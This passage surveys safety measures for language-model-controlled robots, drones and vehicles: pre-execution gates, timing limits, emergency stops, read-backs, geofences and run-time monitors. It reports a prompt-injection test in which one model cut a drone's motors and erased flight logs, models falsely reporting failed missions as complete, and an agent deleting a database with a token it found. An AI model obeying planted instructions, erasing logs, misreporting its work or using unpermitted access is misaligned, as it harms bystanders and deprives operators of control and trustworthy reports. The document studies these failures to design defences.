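*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, a system that checks commands for danger. A language model first lists possible hazards and missing information. SafeGate then applies fixed rules. It refuses the command if a severe hazard is unavoidable, asks for any critical information that is missing, and otherwise allows the command with conditions that the robot must follow. For example, it should ask a question if the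 command is "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" and the robot has no information about what is in the bottle.

They compared SafeGate with two older language models on 230 tasks.

| Method | Safe tasks allowed | Safe tasks questioned | Ambiguous tasks questioned | Unsafe tasks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 4.8% | 28.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 48.2% | 91.3% | 0% |
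| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 79.5% | 71.7% | 0% |

GPT-4o asked about nearly all of the ambiguous tasks, but also about almost half of the safe ones. SafeGate interrupted far less often, but it asked about little more than a quarter of the ambiguous tasks. Neither would suit an operator who wants questions only when they are needed.

The gate by Sobczak and colleagues has a language model score each command from 0 to 1 for three problems: ambiguity, objects that do not exist, and contradictions such as a refrigerator in the bedroom. It combines them as follows:

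risk = 0.30 × ambiguity + 0.40 × missing objects + 0.30 × contradiction

The robot acts if the total risk score is 0.30 or less, asks if it is between 0.30 and 0.70, and refuses above that. Separate limits on individual problems catch a severe one even when the total is moderate. For example, a command to go to a piano that does not exist might score 0.9 for missing objects and 0 for the rest. The total would be only 0.36, so the robot would normally ask, but it refuses because the score for missing objects is above the separate limit of 0.80.

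Sobczak and colleagues chose the weights by trying different values on a small set of examples. On the full TRUST-NAV set of 206 commands, the system with the gate asked for clarification on 87.8% of the ambiguous commands, compared with 58.5% for the same model and map tools without the gate. But it planned 42.6% of the longer, valid tasks correctly, compared with 65.6% without the gate. A simpler language model planner chose the right response slightly more often overall, 85.0% of the time against 84.0% for the system with the gate. The gate helped mainly with ambiguous and contradictory commands, so its value depends on how common those commands are.

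### Too many questions

People may tire of a machine that keeps asking. In one of KnowNo's tests, a robot arm sorted three food items according to a person's preferences, and it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. An operator who has approved twenty harmless commands in a row may approve the next one without reading it, in which case asking gives no protection.

There is little direct evidence on whether people tire of a robot's requests for help. *Help, Anyone?* (2016) reports that all 38 participants were willing to help a robot that failed repeatedly, but one pair did not respond to several requests until the experimenter told them to follow the robot's instructions. People in a supervised experiment are probably more patient than someone who works with the same robot every day.

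A designer can make the robot ask fewer questions by raising the penalty for asking, but the robot then takes more risk. Derner tested a loss table that raises the penalty for asking about a clear command from 1 to 2, and about an unsafe one from 2 to 3. When a command could be either clear or unsafe, the robot needs a probability of at least 17/19 that it is clear before acting, down from 18/19. It would then act despite up to a 10.5% chance that the command is unsafe, twice the previous limit.

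It would be better to remove unnecessary questions. Derner suggests monitoring the share of commands that operators confirm without changes. If that share rises, the confirmation gate has probably become too strict for its new surroundings.

### People who prefer a robot that tries

Derner cites a 2026 user study by Horter and colleagues in which people preferred a robot that tried something to one that refused. This is a good reason to count refusals against a system, as CATWAY does for clear and ambiguous commands. It is a weaker reason to carry out unsafe commands, because they may hurt people other than the person giving the order, such as children in the playground who have not agreed to the risk from an operator's drone.

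The explanation for a refusal matters too. Zhu and Williams asked people how a robot should respond to requests that were both improper and beyond its abilities. Their results suggest that the robot should always include the moral reason. If a drone whose battery is too low is told to film children at the school, answering only "My battery is low" would imply that the request is acceptable once the battery is charged.

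### Confident mistakes

All these gates have trouble when a model is confidently wrong. When Gemma 4 ran without a reasoning step, all ten votes were "clear" for 199 of the household test commands, but 38 of those commands had a different label. Some of the labels may be debatable. Even so, ten votes from one model are much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions, because the same misunderstanding can affect every vote.

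The rule of least expected loss cannot correct bad probabilities. Suppose the gate gives a command a 0.97 chance of being clear, 0.02 of being ambiguous and 0.01 of being unsafe. The expected loss is 0.30 for acting and 0.99 for asking, so the robot acts. If the true chances are 0.88, 0.02 and 0.10, the expected loss is 2.10 for acting and 1.08 for asking, so the robot should have asked.

SafeGate's fixed rules have a similar weakness, because they can't respond to hazards or missing information that the language model fails to list.

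A gate that checks only the text of a command can also miss grounding errors. "Film the north bridge and stay away from the school" may get ten votes for "clear" and low risk ratings even though the interpreter has linked "the school" to the wrong building.

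## What changes when there are only seconds to act?

Asking the operator a question is useful only if there is time for an answer. When a machine has only seconds to act, the interpreter may respond too slowly or mistime the start or end of an action, or the machine may do harm before anyone notices a mistake. These problems can occur even when the deadline is generous, because a drone with ten minutes to check the bridges may be only six seconds from the school.

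### How far a drone flies during one reply

Ramos Silva and Burke tested models with median response times of 0.6 to 3.1 seconds per turn, where a turn is one request and reply. A drone flying at 10 metres a second covers 6 to 31 metres in that time. Cutting the motors through DroneServer, the system they built, takes two turns, because the server answers the first request with a confirmation code that the model must send back. The drone would cover 12 to 62 metres during those two turns.

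A drone that stops in the air also needs room to brake:

stopping distance = speed × response time + speed² / (2 × braking rate)

Suppose the drone can slow down by 5 metres a second every second. From 10 metres a second, it needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to brake, so it travels 16 to 41 metres in all before stopping if the model needs one turn to order the stop. If only 20 metres are clear, the drone can safely fly at up to about 11 metres a second with the fastest model and about 5.5 with the slowest.

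Even those speeds are optimistic, because half of all turns take longer than the median. In the team's flights with real drones, the speed limit was 2 metres a second and the larger cage was about 6 metres across. At that speed, a drone would travel 6.2 metres during a 3.1-second turn. A safety pilot therefore held a radio switch that could cut the motors without involving the model or the server. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that emergency stops should not depend on a language model.

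### The DroneServer tests

The main tests used eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, counting Grok 4.20 with and without a reasoning step as two models. Each model attempted eight flight missions five times on simulated versions of two widely used autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4.

Six missions were routine: hover for about ten seconds, fly 60 metres north, fly a square, upload and fly a plan, fly out and return, and read and change an autopilot setting. The other two tested safety. One included an order to leave the permitted zone, and the other included a planted instruction to cut the motors. Separate tests covered a flight to the nearest hospital and a survey of sixteen points. Each order was a paragraph of plain English with no worked example. The team scored the flights from records that the model could not alter.

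The team first scored the hover mission only on height and landing, and all 110 trials passed. It then scored the length of the hover as well. The table shows how many of the eleven models passed at least 90% of the routine missions under each scoring rule.

| Autopilot | Pass rates, hover time not scored | Models at 90% or more, hover time not scored | Models at 90% or more, hover time scored |
|---|---|---|---|
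| ArduPilot | 75.9% to 100% | 8 | 1 |
| PX4 | 60.0% to 100% | 7 | 3 |

One timing requirement could change the result this much because each model made only about 30 routine flights on each autopilot. A model that failed four of its five hovers would score at most 26 out of 30, or 87%.

A defect in the server, not the models, caused some failures. In 13 PX4 trials, the server accepted a flight plan and reported that the mission had started, but did not fly the plan.

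### Keeping time without a clock

The 110 hovers, of which only 26 came within two seconds of the target, ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, with a median of 8.3. Because a model can wait only by making more calls, the length of a hover depends on two numbers:

hover time = number of status checks × time per turn

Four checks at 2.5 seconds each give the correct hover time of 10 seconds, but a faster model that takes 1 second per check finishes its four checks in 4 seconds and ends the hover too early.

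On the real drones, none of the nine hovers came within two seconds of the requested time. But five of the orders asked for "at least" a certain time, and all five of those hovers lasted long enough.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) attributes the difficulty to models receiving pieces of text but no signal of time passing. Old information can therefore look current. A drone flying at 10 metres a second may be 200 metres from the position it reported 20 seconds ago. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) found that agents' decisions about when to call a tool often matched poorly with people's sense of how much time had passed. When DroneServer's position data is out of date, it rejects commands that would start a movement but still allows those that bring the drone back.

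Telling a model the time helps, but only partly. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of models negotiated over a job under a time limit. Some received only the limit, while others also received the time remaining at every turn. This changed the outcomes, which suggests that the models often failed to keep track of time by themselves. But *AgentTime* (2026) notes that agents still fail even with timestamps.

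Ramos Silva and Burke propose adding a timestamp to every status message and giving the model a wait function timed by ordinary code. The wait function looks like the more reliable of the two, because the model would only have to write "10 seconds" once. Code could also count down the ten minutes for the bridges and send the drones home in time.

### Reports that come too early

In 62 of the 124 failed trials, the model wrote that everything had gone well, and an operator who reads that may not look for a problem. One closing report had "MISSION COMPLETE" beside a position 1,209 metres from the launch point.

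Some of the false reports arose partly because the server returned "success" before the drone had moved. A drone flying at 10 metres a second needs at least 6 seconds to cover 60 metres, so a model that treats that message as confirmation of arrival may send the next command when the drone has flown only a few metres. This kind of mistake contributed to 20 failed trials, the largest group of failures.

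The figure of one half applies only to failed flights. If the models also reported success on all 913 flights that passed, about 6% of their success reports were false. That share is small, but an operator can't tell from the wording which reports are false.

Models handled clear error messages much better. The server refused at least one command in 27 of the routine trials, and 22 of those trials still passed. A movement command that returned "accepted, not yet arrived" would probably prevent many of the false reports.

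### What a model adds to a script

Ramos Silva and Burke also flew the missions using a script with fixed steps and no language model. It passed all eight routine and safety missions on ArduPilot, and all 40 runs on PX4 after the team fixed the server. It was faster than the models, and its timing was exact.

The server can also store a whole plan and monitor it to the end. In one such flight, the script started a survey and then lost its connection for four minutes, but the drone still completed all 19 steps in 37.8 minutes. When models supervised a shorter survey, only three of nine trials passed.

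The order for the hospital mission did not say where the hospital was, so a script could not have carried it out without someone rewriting it. In the final results, 37 of 51 trials (73%) passed. In another test, five models received an order to roll an imaginary die, fly one metre in the direction it gave, and land. All five succeeded on both real drones, though the ten successes took twenty attempts.

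A script is the better choice for a time-critical job that someone can plan in advance. An operator could use a language model to set up the bridge inspection and then let ordinary code fly it.

### Stopping a machine in time

Suppose the interpreter has chosen a bad route, and a drone flying at 10 metres a second is 60 metres from the school's boundary. The operator takes 3 seconds to notice and 1 second to say "stop", and the speech software needs another half a second. The drone has then flown 45 metres, and the model has not yet started to respond. A button connected to the autopilot would take half a second to press. With the same 10 metres for braking, the distances are:

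| How the drone stops | Distance flown |
|---|---|
| Spoken order, fastest model | 61 metres |
| Spoken order, slowest model | 86 metres |
| Button, operator notices after 3 seconds | 45 metres |
| Button, operator notices after 5 seconds | 65 metres |

The spoken order comes too late even with the fastest model. The button works if the operator is watching that drone, but not if they are watching another one and notice two seconds later. Then only a limit that works without the operator can keep the drone out. Software can do harm just as quickly, as when the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. Summer Yue's typed stop messages had no effect.

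DroneServer's geofence is a limit of this kind, and no drone crossed it in the 110 trials with an order to leave the permitted zone. The open-source program that DroneServer was developed from has no geofence, and with it the drone left the zone in 9 of 30 trials of the same order. But DroneServer's geofence restricts only horizontal position, not height, which has a separate limit, and it cannot stop a command that another program sends directly to the autopilot.

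The confirmation code was much weaker. In the other safety mission, the text given to the model contained a planted instruction to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and erase the flight logs, a kind of attack called prompt injection. The server rejected every invented code and refused the climb. But Grok 4.20 without its reasoning step cut the motors in all ten trials by sending back the real code, and it erased the logs in six. The drone was on the ground with its motors off, so nothing moved. The same model refused every time when it used its reasoning step.

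The code failed because the server sent its warning to the model and not to a person. The code can catch an accidental call, but a manipulated model can confirm its own mistake. Ramos Silva and Burke suggest a button for the operator to press, but they have not built one.

Such a button would add a few seconds, which is acceptable before erasing logs but not before an emergency landing. DroneServer therefore requires no code for an emergency order to land or return. Cutting the motors is a harder case because it is the quickest way to stop the propellers but makes a flying drone fall.

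### What the flights did not test

Ramos Silva and Burke didn't test ambiguous orders or changes of plan in flight, so their results don't show what would happen if an operator called out, "Leave the south bridge, there's someone in the river," when the drone was halfway to the bridge. The model would have to drop part of its plan, keep the rest and work out where to look while the drone kept moving. Even GPT-6 Astra did worse on simulated robot tasks when the simulation kept running while it was thinking.

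The pass rates are also somewhat inflated. The team changed some scoring rules and fixed parts of its server after flights had taken place, and it replaced only failed or interrupted trials with new ones. Because results vary from run to run, repeating only the failures raises the pass rate. When the team repeated 17 PX4 trials that had passed, three failed.

All the real flights took place inside netted cages, no higher than 3 metres. The team scored 27 of them, and 25 passed. But short flights in a cage show little about how a model would handle wind, traffic or a lost signal over a town.

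### Speech in noise and under stress

An urgent order is often a spoken one, and the operator may be shouting beside a road. Researchers measure transcription mistakes by the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports that the best system has an error rate of about 2% on speech read aloud and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech. *REMORA* (2026) reports a rate of 10.58% on recordings with added noise, where the speech was about three times as powerful as the noise. Wrong words accounted for 9.85 of those percentage points, so when the software made an error, it usually wrote a wrong word instead of leaving a gap that would alert the operator.

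Recordings from body-worn cameras were much harder to transcribe. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports a word error rate of 32.44%, though the sample had only 484 words. Of the 157 errors, 46 were missing words, and a missing "not" can reverse an order.

If mistakes were independent from word to word, the thirteen-word bridge command would contain no errors 77% of the time at a 2% error rate, 23% of the time at 10.58%, and less than 1% of the time at 32.44%. These figures exaggerate the danger because real mistakes tend to cluster and many are harmless, but they still show why a system that works in an office may fail at the roadside.

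People often understand damaged speech better than software does. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), Janak, Dozier and colleagues simulated faults in emergency radio and asked 29 people to type the licence plates they heard spelled out in the radio alphabet ("alpha", "bravo"). The listeners did better than every speech recogniser tested, especially when the signal had long bursts of errors. The recognisers are now a few years old, and the team did not adapt them to the radio alphabet. But if the gap remains, a police officer who can understand a crackling message may wrongly assume that a drone can too.

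There is little evidence about the effects of stress itself. *TRIDENT* (2025), on emergency calls in the Caribbean, cites a study in which training on Jamaican Patois cut the error rate from 89% to 30%. It predicts worse results in real emergencies because callers are upset, the background is loud and people under stress shift further into dialect. It also cites research on voice emotion detection software, whose accuracy fell from 63% in the laboratory to 45.6% on real emergency calls. Neither result measures how well a drone would understand a frightened operator.

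Ameri and colleagues measured how often their drone system carried out critical commands, such as "abort" or "land", in error. Telling the model to allow for words that sound alike cut this rate from 41.4% to 15.3% in noise, and from 32.0% to 7.4% with clean audio. Even 7.4% is too high for a system that acts without checking, so their design asks for confirmation of an "abort" however confident the model is. This prevents false aborts but delays the response to real ones. A drone could instead hover immediately and then ask whether to end the mission, provided that hovering is safe where it is.

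The choice of word also affects accuracy. In the same tests, the system did worst on "zoom", which sounds like "soon" and "zone", and was almost perfect on "altitude". A short word such as "stop" may therefore be a poor choice for emergencies, although the team did not test it separately.

A small detector on the drone could instead recognise a few fixed words without the language model, but it would have to work beside the propellers. *Normalise or condition?* (2026) tested detectors with rotor noise ten times as powerful as the speech. Giving the detector a running estimate of the noise raised the share of words it caught by 8 to 9 percentage points, with fewer than one false alarm an hour. That rate might be acceptable for a word that only makes the drone hover.

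### Emergency orders to vehicles

A small command can lead to an emergency. In February 2026, a driver in China asked a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric car, to "turn off the reading light", and the headlights went out too. *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (Global Times, 2026) reports that attempts to switch them back on failed before the car hit a guardrail. *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command* (Ismail, 2026) adds that the crash happened at night on a highway. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 28 metres every second, so the driver had little time to try a second command.

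It is unclear from the reports whether the software misheard the words or linked them to the wrong lights. The company's remedy works in either case, because drivers can now switch off the headlights of a moving car only by hand. Ismail reports that owners of other electric cars then tested their own. Most of the cars blocked a direct order to turn off the headlights, but some models accepted a vaguer order about "all" the lights. A check that only looks for the word "headlights" misses such orders, so the check should apply to the action instead of the wording.

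Earlier language models often misjudged what a command involved. *Human-Centric Autonomous Systems With LLMs for User Command Reasoning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 1,099 commands that a passenger might give a self-driving car. For each command, GPT-4 answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the command needed the car's outside sensors or might break a traffic law. It answered 89% of the questions correctly but got all eight right for only 38% of the commands, close to the 39% expected if errors were independent (0.89⁸). Some errors came from a vague definition in the test, and current models would probably do better.

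Police officers and firefighters also give orders to vehicles, usually with gestures. In November 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo filed a recall to improve how its cars respond to people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would normally assume that an order to wait still applies when a lorry passes in front of the officer, but the car's software needs a rule for how long an order lasts.

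A second recall covers cars that entered closed motorway lanes. Each recall appears to apply to the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo counted eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. In a separate case on 6 November, California police were holding back traffic to clear debris when a Waymo car edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars, and officers closed the gap (Potter, *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*).

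Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that no written rule covers such a situation, yet other drivers see the police cars weaving ahead and stay behind them. This is another example of implicit intent, with the order coming from an officer. Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, so their weakness seems to be unusual orders more than everyday driving.

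NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, refers to a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews, including cars that drove into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances (*Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*). California has responded by requiring companies to respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and allowing local emergency officials to issue electronic geofencing directives (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*).

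Thirty seconds may be quick enough to get a stationary car out of an ambulance's way, but a car moving at 10 metres a second covers 300 metres in that time. A geofence suits moving cars better because they receive it as a boundary on a map and don't have to interpret a gesture, but an official still needs time to draw it.

### Would faster models solve the problem?

Faster models would shorten the delay itself. If a turn took 0.1 seconds, a drone flying at 10 metres a second would travel only 1 metre while waiting. The robot model π0.5 already responds about that quickly, though it does not reliably follow instructions.

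However, an emergency stop has to work within a known time on every occasion, so a low average delay is not enough. Suppose 99 turns out of 100 take 0.1 seconds and one takes 10 seconds because of a network fault. The average is only about 0.2 seconds, but the drone flies 100 metres during the slow turn. A model reached over the internet can't meet that requirement. Running the model on the drone would remove the network delay, but it would add weight, use power and limit the size of the model.

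Faster replies can also be worse. Iannoli and colleagues found that smaller models built for quick replies generally did worse than larger ones at controlling ten simulated drones, with exceptions such as Grok 4.1 Fast, which came second in two of the four missions. Newer fast models are probably better. Similarly, Grok 4.20 refused the planted order to cut the motors only when it used its reasoning step, which takes extra time.

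Making a model faster doesn't give it a way to measure time. If a faster model makes the same number of status checks during a hover, it ends the hover sooner, so upgrading to one could make the timing worse.

Faster models also leave the operator less time to step in. Ten tool calls at 3.1 seconds each take 31 seconds, long enough for someone to read the first few and object. At 0.3 seconds each, they take 3 seconds. A designer can restore some of the delay for actions that cannot be undone and are not urgent, such as deleting a database.

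## How can a misread command be caught before it does harm?

A pause before an irreversible action helps only if someone or something finds the mistake during it. Two methods can help, and they catch different mistakes. The system can show its interpretation to the operator, who knows what the command was supposed to mean. Ordinary code can also check each action against preset limits in a fraction of a second, without human attention.

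### Reading the order back

In air traffic control, a pilot repeats each important instruction, and the controller listens for differences. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) examines how well this works, using 48 hours of recordings from eight American approach-control centres. Pilots repeated 60% of the 9,409 messages containing instructions or other substantive information in full and 26% in part. They answered the rest with "roger" or a question, or did not reply.

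Pilots made 81 errors, in about 1% of their read-backs. Controllers missed 32 of the 81, or 40%.

| Subject of the error | Errors | Missed by the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | 29 | 16 |
| Radio frequency | 21 | 5 |
| Altitude | 14 | 3 |
| Speed | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 7 | 3 |

Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers catch wrong frequencies and altitudes more often because they assign the same ones all day. In one error that a controller missed, the pilot swapped the two numbers in the order, reading back a heading of 210 and a speed of 310 instead of a heading of 310 and a speed of 210.

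The error rate rose from 0.7% for messages with one piece of information to 3.6% for those with five. It fell again for even longer messages, perhaps because pilots could predict much of what these contained. The bridge order has at least four pieces of information (two bridges, a deadline and the school), so a system might do better to read it back in two parts.

In a later study, *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City*, Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues (2017) found a similar error rate, with nine read-back errors in 1,169 instructions (0.77%). Controllers did not correct two of the nine. With so few errors, the true share that controllers miss could be anywhere from about 3% to 60%, so the study does not show that they had become better at catching errors.

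These figures suggest that much of read-back's good record in aviation comes from trained speakers who use standard phrases and make few errors, since listeners catch only some of the errors that occur. On American freight railways, the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) reports that 79% of radio exchanges at three dispatch centres contained at least one error and that 95% of the errors went undetected. That count covers every kind of communication error, so it is not directly comparable with the 1% for pilots, but it is a reason not to assume that every team that talks by radio will do as well as pilots and controllers.

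Software can help check read-backs. The system in *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* (2026) extracts the aircraft's name, the command and the number from both the instruction and the read-back, then compares them. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.05% accuracy at classifying read-backs in a partly synthetic set of conversations. That may not be accurate enough for routine use, because wrong read-backs are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 read-backs are wrong and the software classifies 91% of both right and wrong ones correctly. It would flag about 9 of the 10 errors along with 89 correct read-backs, so only about one in eleven alarms would be real.

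### What a machine should repeat

A useful read-back of the bridge order gives the result of grounding: "Filming Mill Bridge and Station Bridge, finishing by 10:10, staying 150 metres from Hill Road School." An operator who meant a different bridge can spot the mistake from the names. If the drone system only repeated the order's words, the operator would learn only that it had recognised them correctly.

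Repeating a message correctly does not expose a mistake about its meaning. Before the 2024 runway collision at Haneda airport in Japan, which Deng and colleagues cite, a crew took information about the order of departures as permission to enter the runway.

Code should generate the read-back from the stored plan, as LIMP does when it uses fixed rules to turn a formula into English. If a language model writes the read-back from the conversation instead, the read-back may match the operator's order even when the plan does not. The action can still go wrong after an accurate read-back. Cardosi and colleagues describe a pilot who read back the right radio frequency and then dialled the wrong one.

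### Showing the plan before it runs

Places and routes are easier to check in a picture than in a sentence. *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a headset preview in which a semi-transparent copy of the robot's arm appears where the real arm will end up. An arrow marks the robot's destination, green cubes mark its planned route, and blue cubes mark the short stretch that it keeps recalculating to avoid obstacles.

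In *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control*, Grubert, Dudley and colleagues (2026) go further and propose letting the person correct the plan by hand in the same view. For example, an operator of several robot arms looks at an object and says "move this to the left bin". The display would show which object the system has chosen, which arm will move and along what path. They also point out that a path that avoids every collision can still be wrong, for example if it brings an arm close to a patient's face. They did not test the proposal with users.

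Tests of simpler displays give mixed results. In *PerceptTwin*, Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026) asked 93 people to predict whether a robot's plan would succeed. Depending on the question, they saw either a video of the robot's three-dimensional map or a simulation of the robot carrying out the plan. Some plans failed because the robot could not carry out a step, such as opening a fridge while its only hand held a mug. Others failed because every step worked but the result was wrong, such as a tower of blocks in the wrong order.

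Gauthier and colleagues found that the simulation improved people's accuracy by up to 18% on average for plans with an impossible step, but found no statistically significant improvement for plans that ran to the end. The simulation had an advantage on impossible steps because it could display an error message. A drone that films the wrong bridge, like the wrongly ordered tower, triggers no error message because every step works.

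Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Eyes*, measured how quickly people stop a robot that has misread an order. Each of 33 participants gave a robot six spoken orders, such as "put the spray can onto the white plate", and had to say "stop" if it did something else. The team had set the robot to misread four of the six. A screen on its head showed eyes that turned towards whatever the robot was about to handle. In half of the trials, the eyes also showed a picture of that object or plate.

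| Robot's mistake | Average time to "stop", ordinary eyes | Average time to "stop", eyes with picture |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 5.5 seconds | 4.7 seconds |
| Wrong plate | 15.8 seconds | 14.6 seconds |

The pictures saved about 0.9 seconds on average, enough time for a drone moving at 10 metres a second to fly 9 metres. They could have saved much more, because the eyes turned to the wrong plate well before the arm did. A few people stopped the robot about 10 seconds earlier than was usual without the pictures. Most of the others appeared to notice the wrong plate early but waited for the arm to move before they spoke.

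Krüger and colleagues offer the sensible explanation that a robot may look at something because it is about to act or only because it is scanning the table. Nobody had told the participants what the eyes meant, and training might make people quicker. A label such as "next destination" would also remove the doubt. But a robot that gets four out of six orders wrong keeps people alert, and operators may react more slowly when their system is nearly always right.

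Augmented reality, which can draw a robot's planned movements over a person's view of the room, may also help. *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025) cites an earlier user study in which people did a task faster and more accurately with a headset that showed the robot's planned movements than with an ordinary two-dimensional display. Better task performance doesn't show that people would notice a misread command, so designers should test for that separately.

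### Why approval weakens

Asking for approval works only if the person compares the plan with what they wanted. This takes time, and it is often needed when people are busiest. In the Kansas City recordings, the radio channel was in use 21% of the time in the quietest hour and 64% in the busiest. The busy periods came with heavy traffic, bad weather and turbulence, when pilots were most likely to need something. Lennertz and colleagues note that controllers may then talk faster, which makes errors more likely, while pilots have less chance to read instructions back.

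The same thing can happen to someone approving plans. Suppose an operator needs 8 seconds to compare a route with the order, and each of ten drones asks for approval once a minute. Checking every route would take 80 seconds of work each minute, so the operator can either let drones wait or approve some routes without checking them properly. Spending 2 seconds on each route would take only 20 seconds a minute, but 2 seconds is hardly enough to find the school on a map.

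Repetition can also lead an operator to miss a mistake. Cardosi and colleagues write that people are "predisposed to hear what we expect to hear". If the last hundred routes were right, the operator expects the next one to be right too. An interpreter that makes fewer mistakes could therefore make the remaining ones harder to catch.

When time is short, approval may be impossible. A drone 6 seconds from the school arrives before an 8-second check finishes. A detailed simulation takes even longer to prepare. For a scene with about 30 objects, PerceptTwin took about five minutes with ready-made 3D models and about an hour when it generated its own.

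Approval is most useful once per mission, before take-off, when the operator has time to check the plan. In three-drone tests by Ji and colleagues, operators reviewed plans at this stage and prevented many failures. The approval request should show the places, times and limits that the interpreter worked out from the order, and leave out what is the same on every flight. Grubert and colleagues add that a plan can become unsuitable after approval, for example when people move into the area. The system should then request approval again, but it should not do so for small changes, such as a drone shifting its route by two metres to avoid a tree.

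### Limits that need no person

Some safeguards work even when the operator is not watching. The simplest is to withhold permissions the job does not need. If an agent's token only lets it read the bridge database, the agent cannot delete the database, however it interprets "clean up". The token that the agent found at PocketOS was not limited this way.

Another safeguard is to make actions reversible. Railway now waits 48 hours before making a deletion final, so many misread commands cause only inconvenience. Physical actions are harder to reverse, but a drone can often choose a step that leaves other actions possible, such as hovering while someone checks the order. A stop control that bypasses the language model, like the safety pilot's radio switch in the tests by Ramos Silva and Burke, works without the model having to understand the command, though a person must press it.

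Limits on movement, such as a geofence or a maximum height, work best as part of a fixed series of tests. In DroneServer, Ramos Silva and Burke check every request in the same order:

1. Is this client allowed to send this kind of command?
2. Does the command suit the drone's present state, and how dangerous is it?
3. Are requests arriving too fast?
4. If the command needs a confirmation code, is the code valid?
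5. Are the height, speed and coordinates within bounds, and is the target inside the geofence?
6. Are the command's other preconditions met?

A command reaches the drone only if it passes the checks. A valid confirmation code does not override the bounds or the fence, and if the checking software itself fails, it blocks the command. Each refusal includes the rule number and a suggested remedy, so the model can propose something else.

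Checks of this kind also contain mistakes. Ramos Silva and Burke found during testing that a fault in the height check could have hidden a breach of the geofence. Another fault left one form of emergency stop without the confirmation step they had intended. They fixed both in August 2026. Someone still has to look for such faults, but they are easier to find than a language model's because the code is short and gives the same answer every time.

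### Run-time assurance

In aviation, putting a simple check around a complicated component is called run-time assurance. Nobody can prove that a large language model will always give a safe command, because it has billions of parameters and its output can vary. Engineers therefore check its commands with a small monitor that they can prove correct. If a command would take the aircraft outside its safe limits, the monitor blocks it or hands control to an equally simple recovery function.

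To protect the school, the monitor could read the drone's position and speed many times a second and calculate how much room the drone needs to stop. At 10 metres a second, the drone needs 10 metres to brake, as before. A delay of 0.1 seconds adds 1 metre, and a designer might add 5 metres for errors in the satellite position. The recovery function must therefore take over when the drone is 16 metres from the fence. The calculation is the same whether the drone is heading for the school because of a misheard word, a wrong map entry or an attack.

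The recovery function matters because refusing the next command does not slow a drone that is already flying towards the fence. Ramos Silva and Burke acknowledge two differences between their prototype, DroneServer, and ASTM F3269, the standard that describes run-time assurance for aircraft. First, DroneServer mostly refuses commands rather than recovering from danger. Second, the standard expects engineers to develop the monitor to a level of reliability set by a formal safety assessment, which Ramos Silva and Burke have not done.

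### The "safety chip"

A fence limits where a machine may go. Many rules also concern the order of events, such as "close the fridge if you have opened it". Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built a check for such rules and called it a safety chip, although it is software. It works in five steps:

1. A person writes the rules in English.
2. A language model translates each rule into temporal logic.
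3. An expert checks the formulas. This is easier than writing them from scratch.
4. Software joins the formulas with AND and turns the result into a chart of the states the robot may pass through.
5. Before each action, code follows the chart to see whether the action would break a rule. If so, it removes the action, and a language model explains the problem to the planner, which tries again.

Suppose the rule is "you have to enter the bedroom before going into the living room". The chart starts in a state called "bedroom not yet visited". If the planner proposes "walk to living room", the code blocks the action because the chart doesn't permit it in that state. Once the robot has been in the bedroom, the chart is in a different state that permits the action. The code also checks the planner's announcement that it has finished, which catches a fridge left open at the end of the task.

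Yang and colleagues tested the chip in a simulated home with one to five rules per task, using GPT-4. One set of tasks involved only moving between rooms, and the other involved handling household objects.

| Method | Rooms: task done | Rooms: rules kept | Objects: task done | Objects: rules kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner without the rules | 90% | 38% | 94% | 30% |
| Rules in plain words, worded by experts | 100% | 54% | 96% | 62% |
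| Safety chip, formulas not checked | 76% | 84% | 88% | 94% |
| Safety chip, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

GPT-4 broke rules in about four out of ten runs, even when the rules were in clear English. A current model would probably follow more of them. The expert's check of the formulas also mattered, because mistranslated rules let some violations through and stopped the robot from finishing some permitted tasks.

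The 100% result is not very surprising, because a run counted as unsafe if it entered a state that the chart forbids, and the chip blocks exactly those states. The result shows that the software works as designed and that blocking actions did not stop the robot from finishing its tasks, but it does not show that the rules covered every danger.

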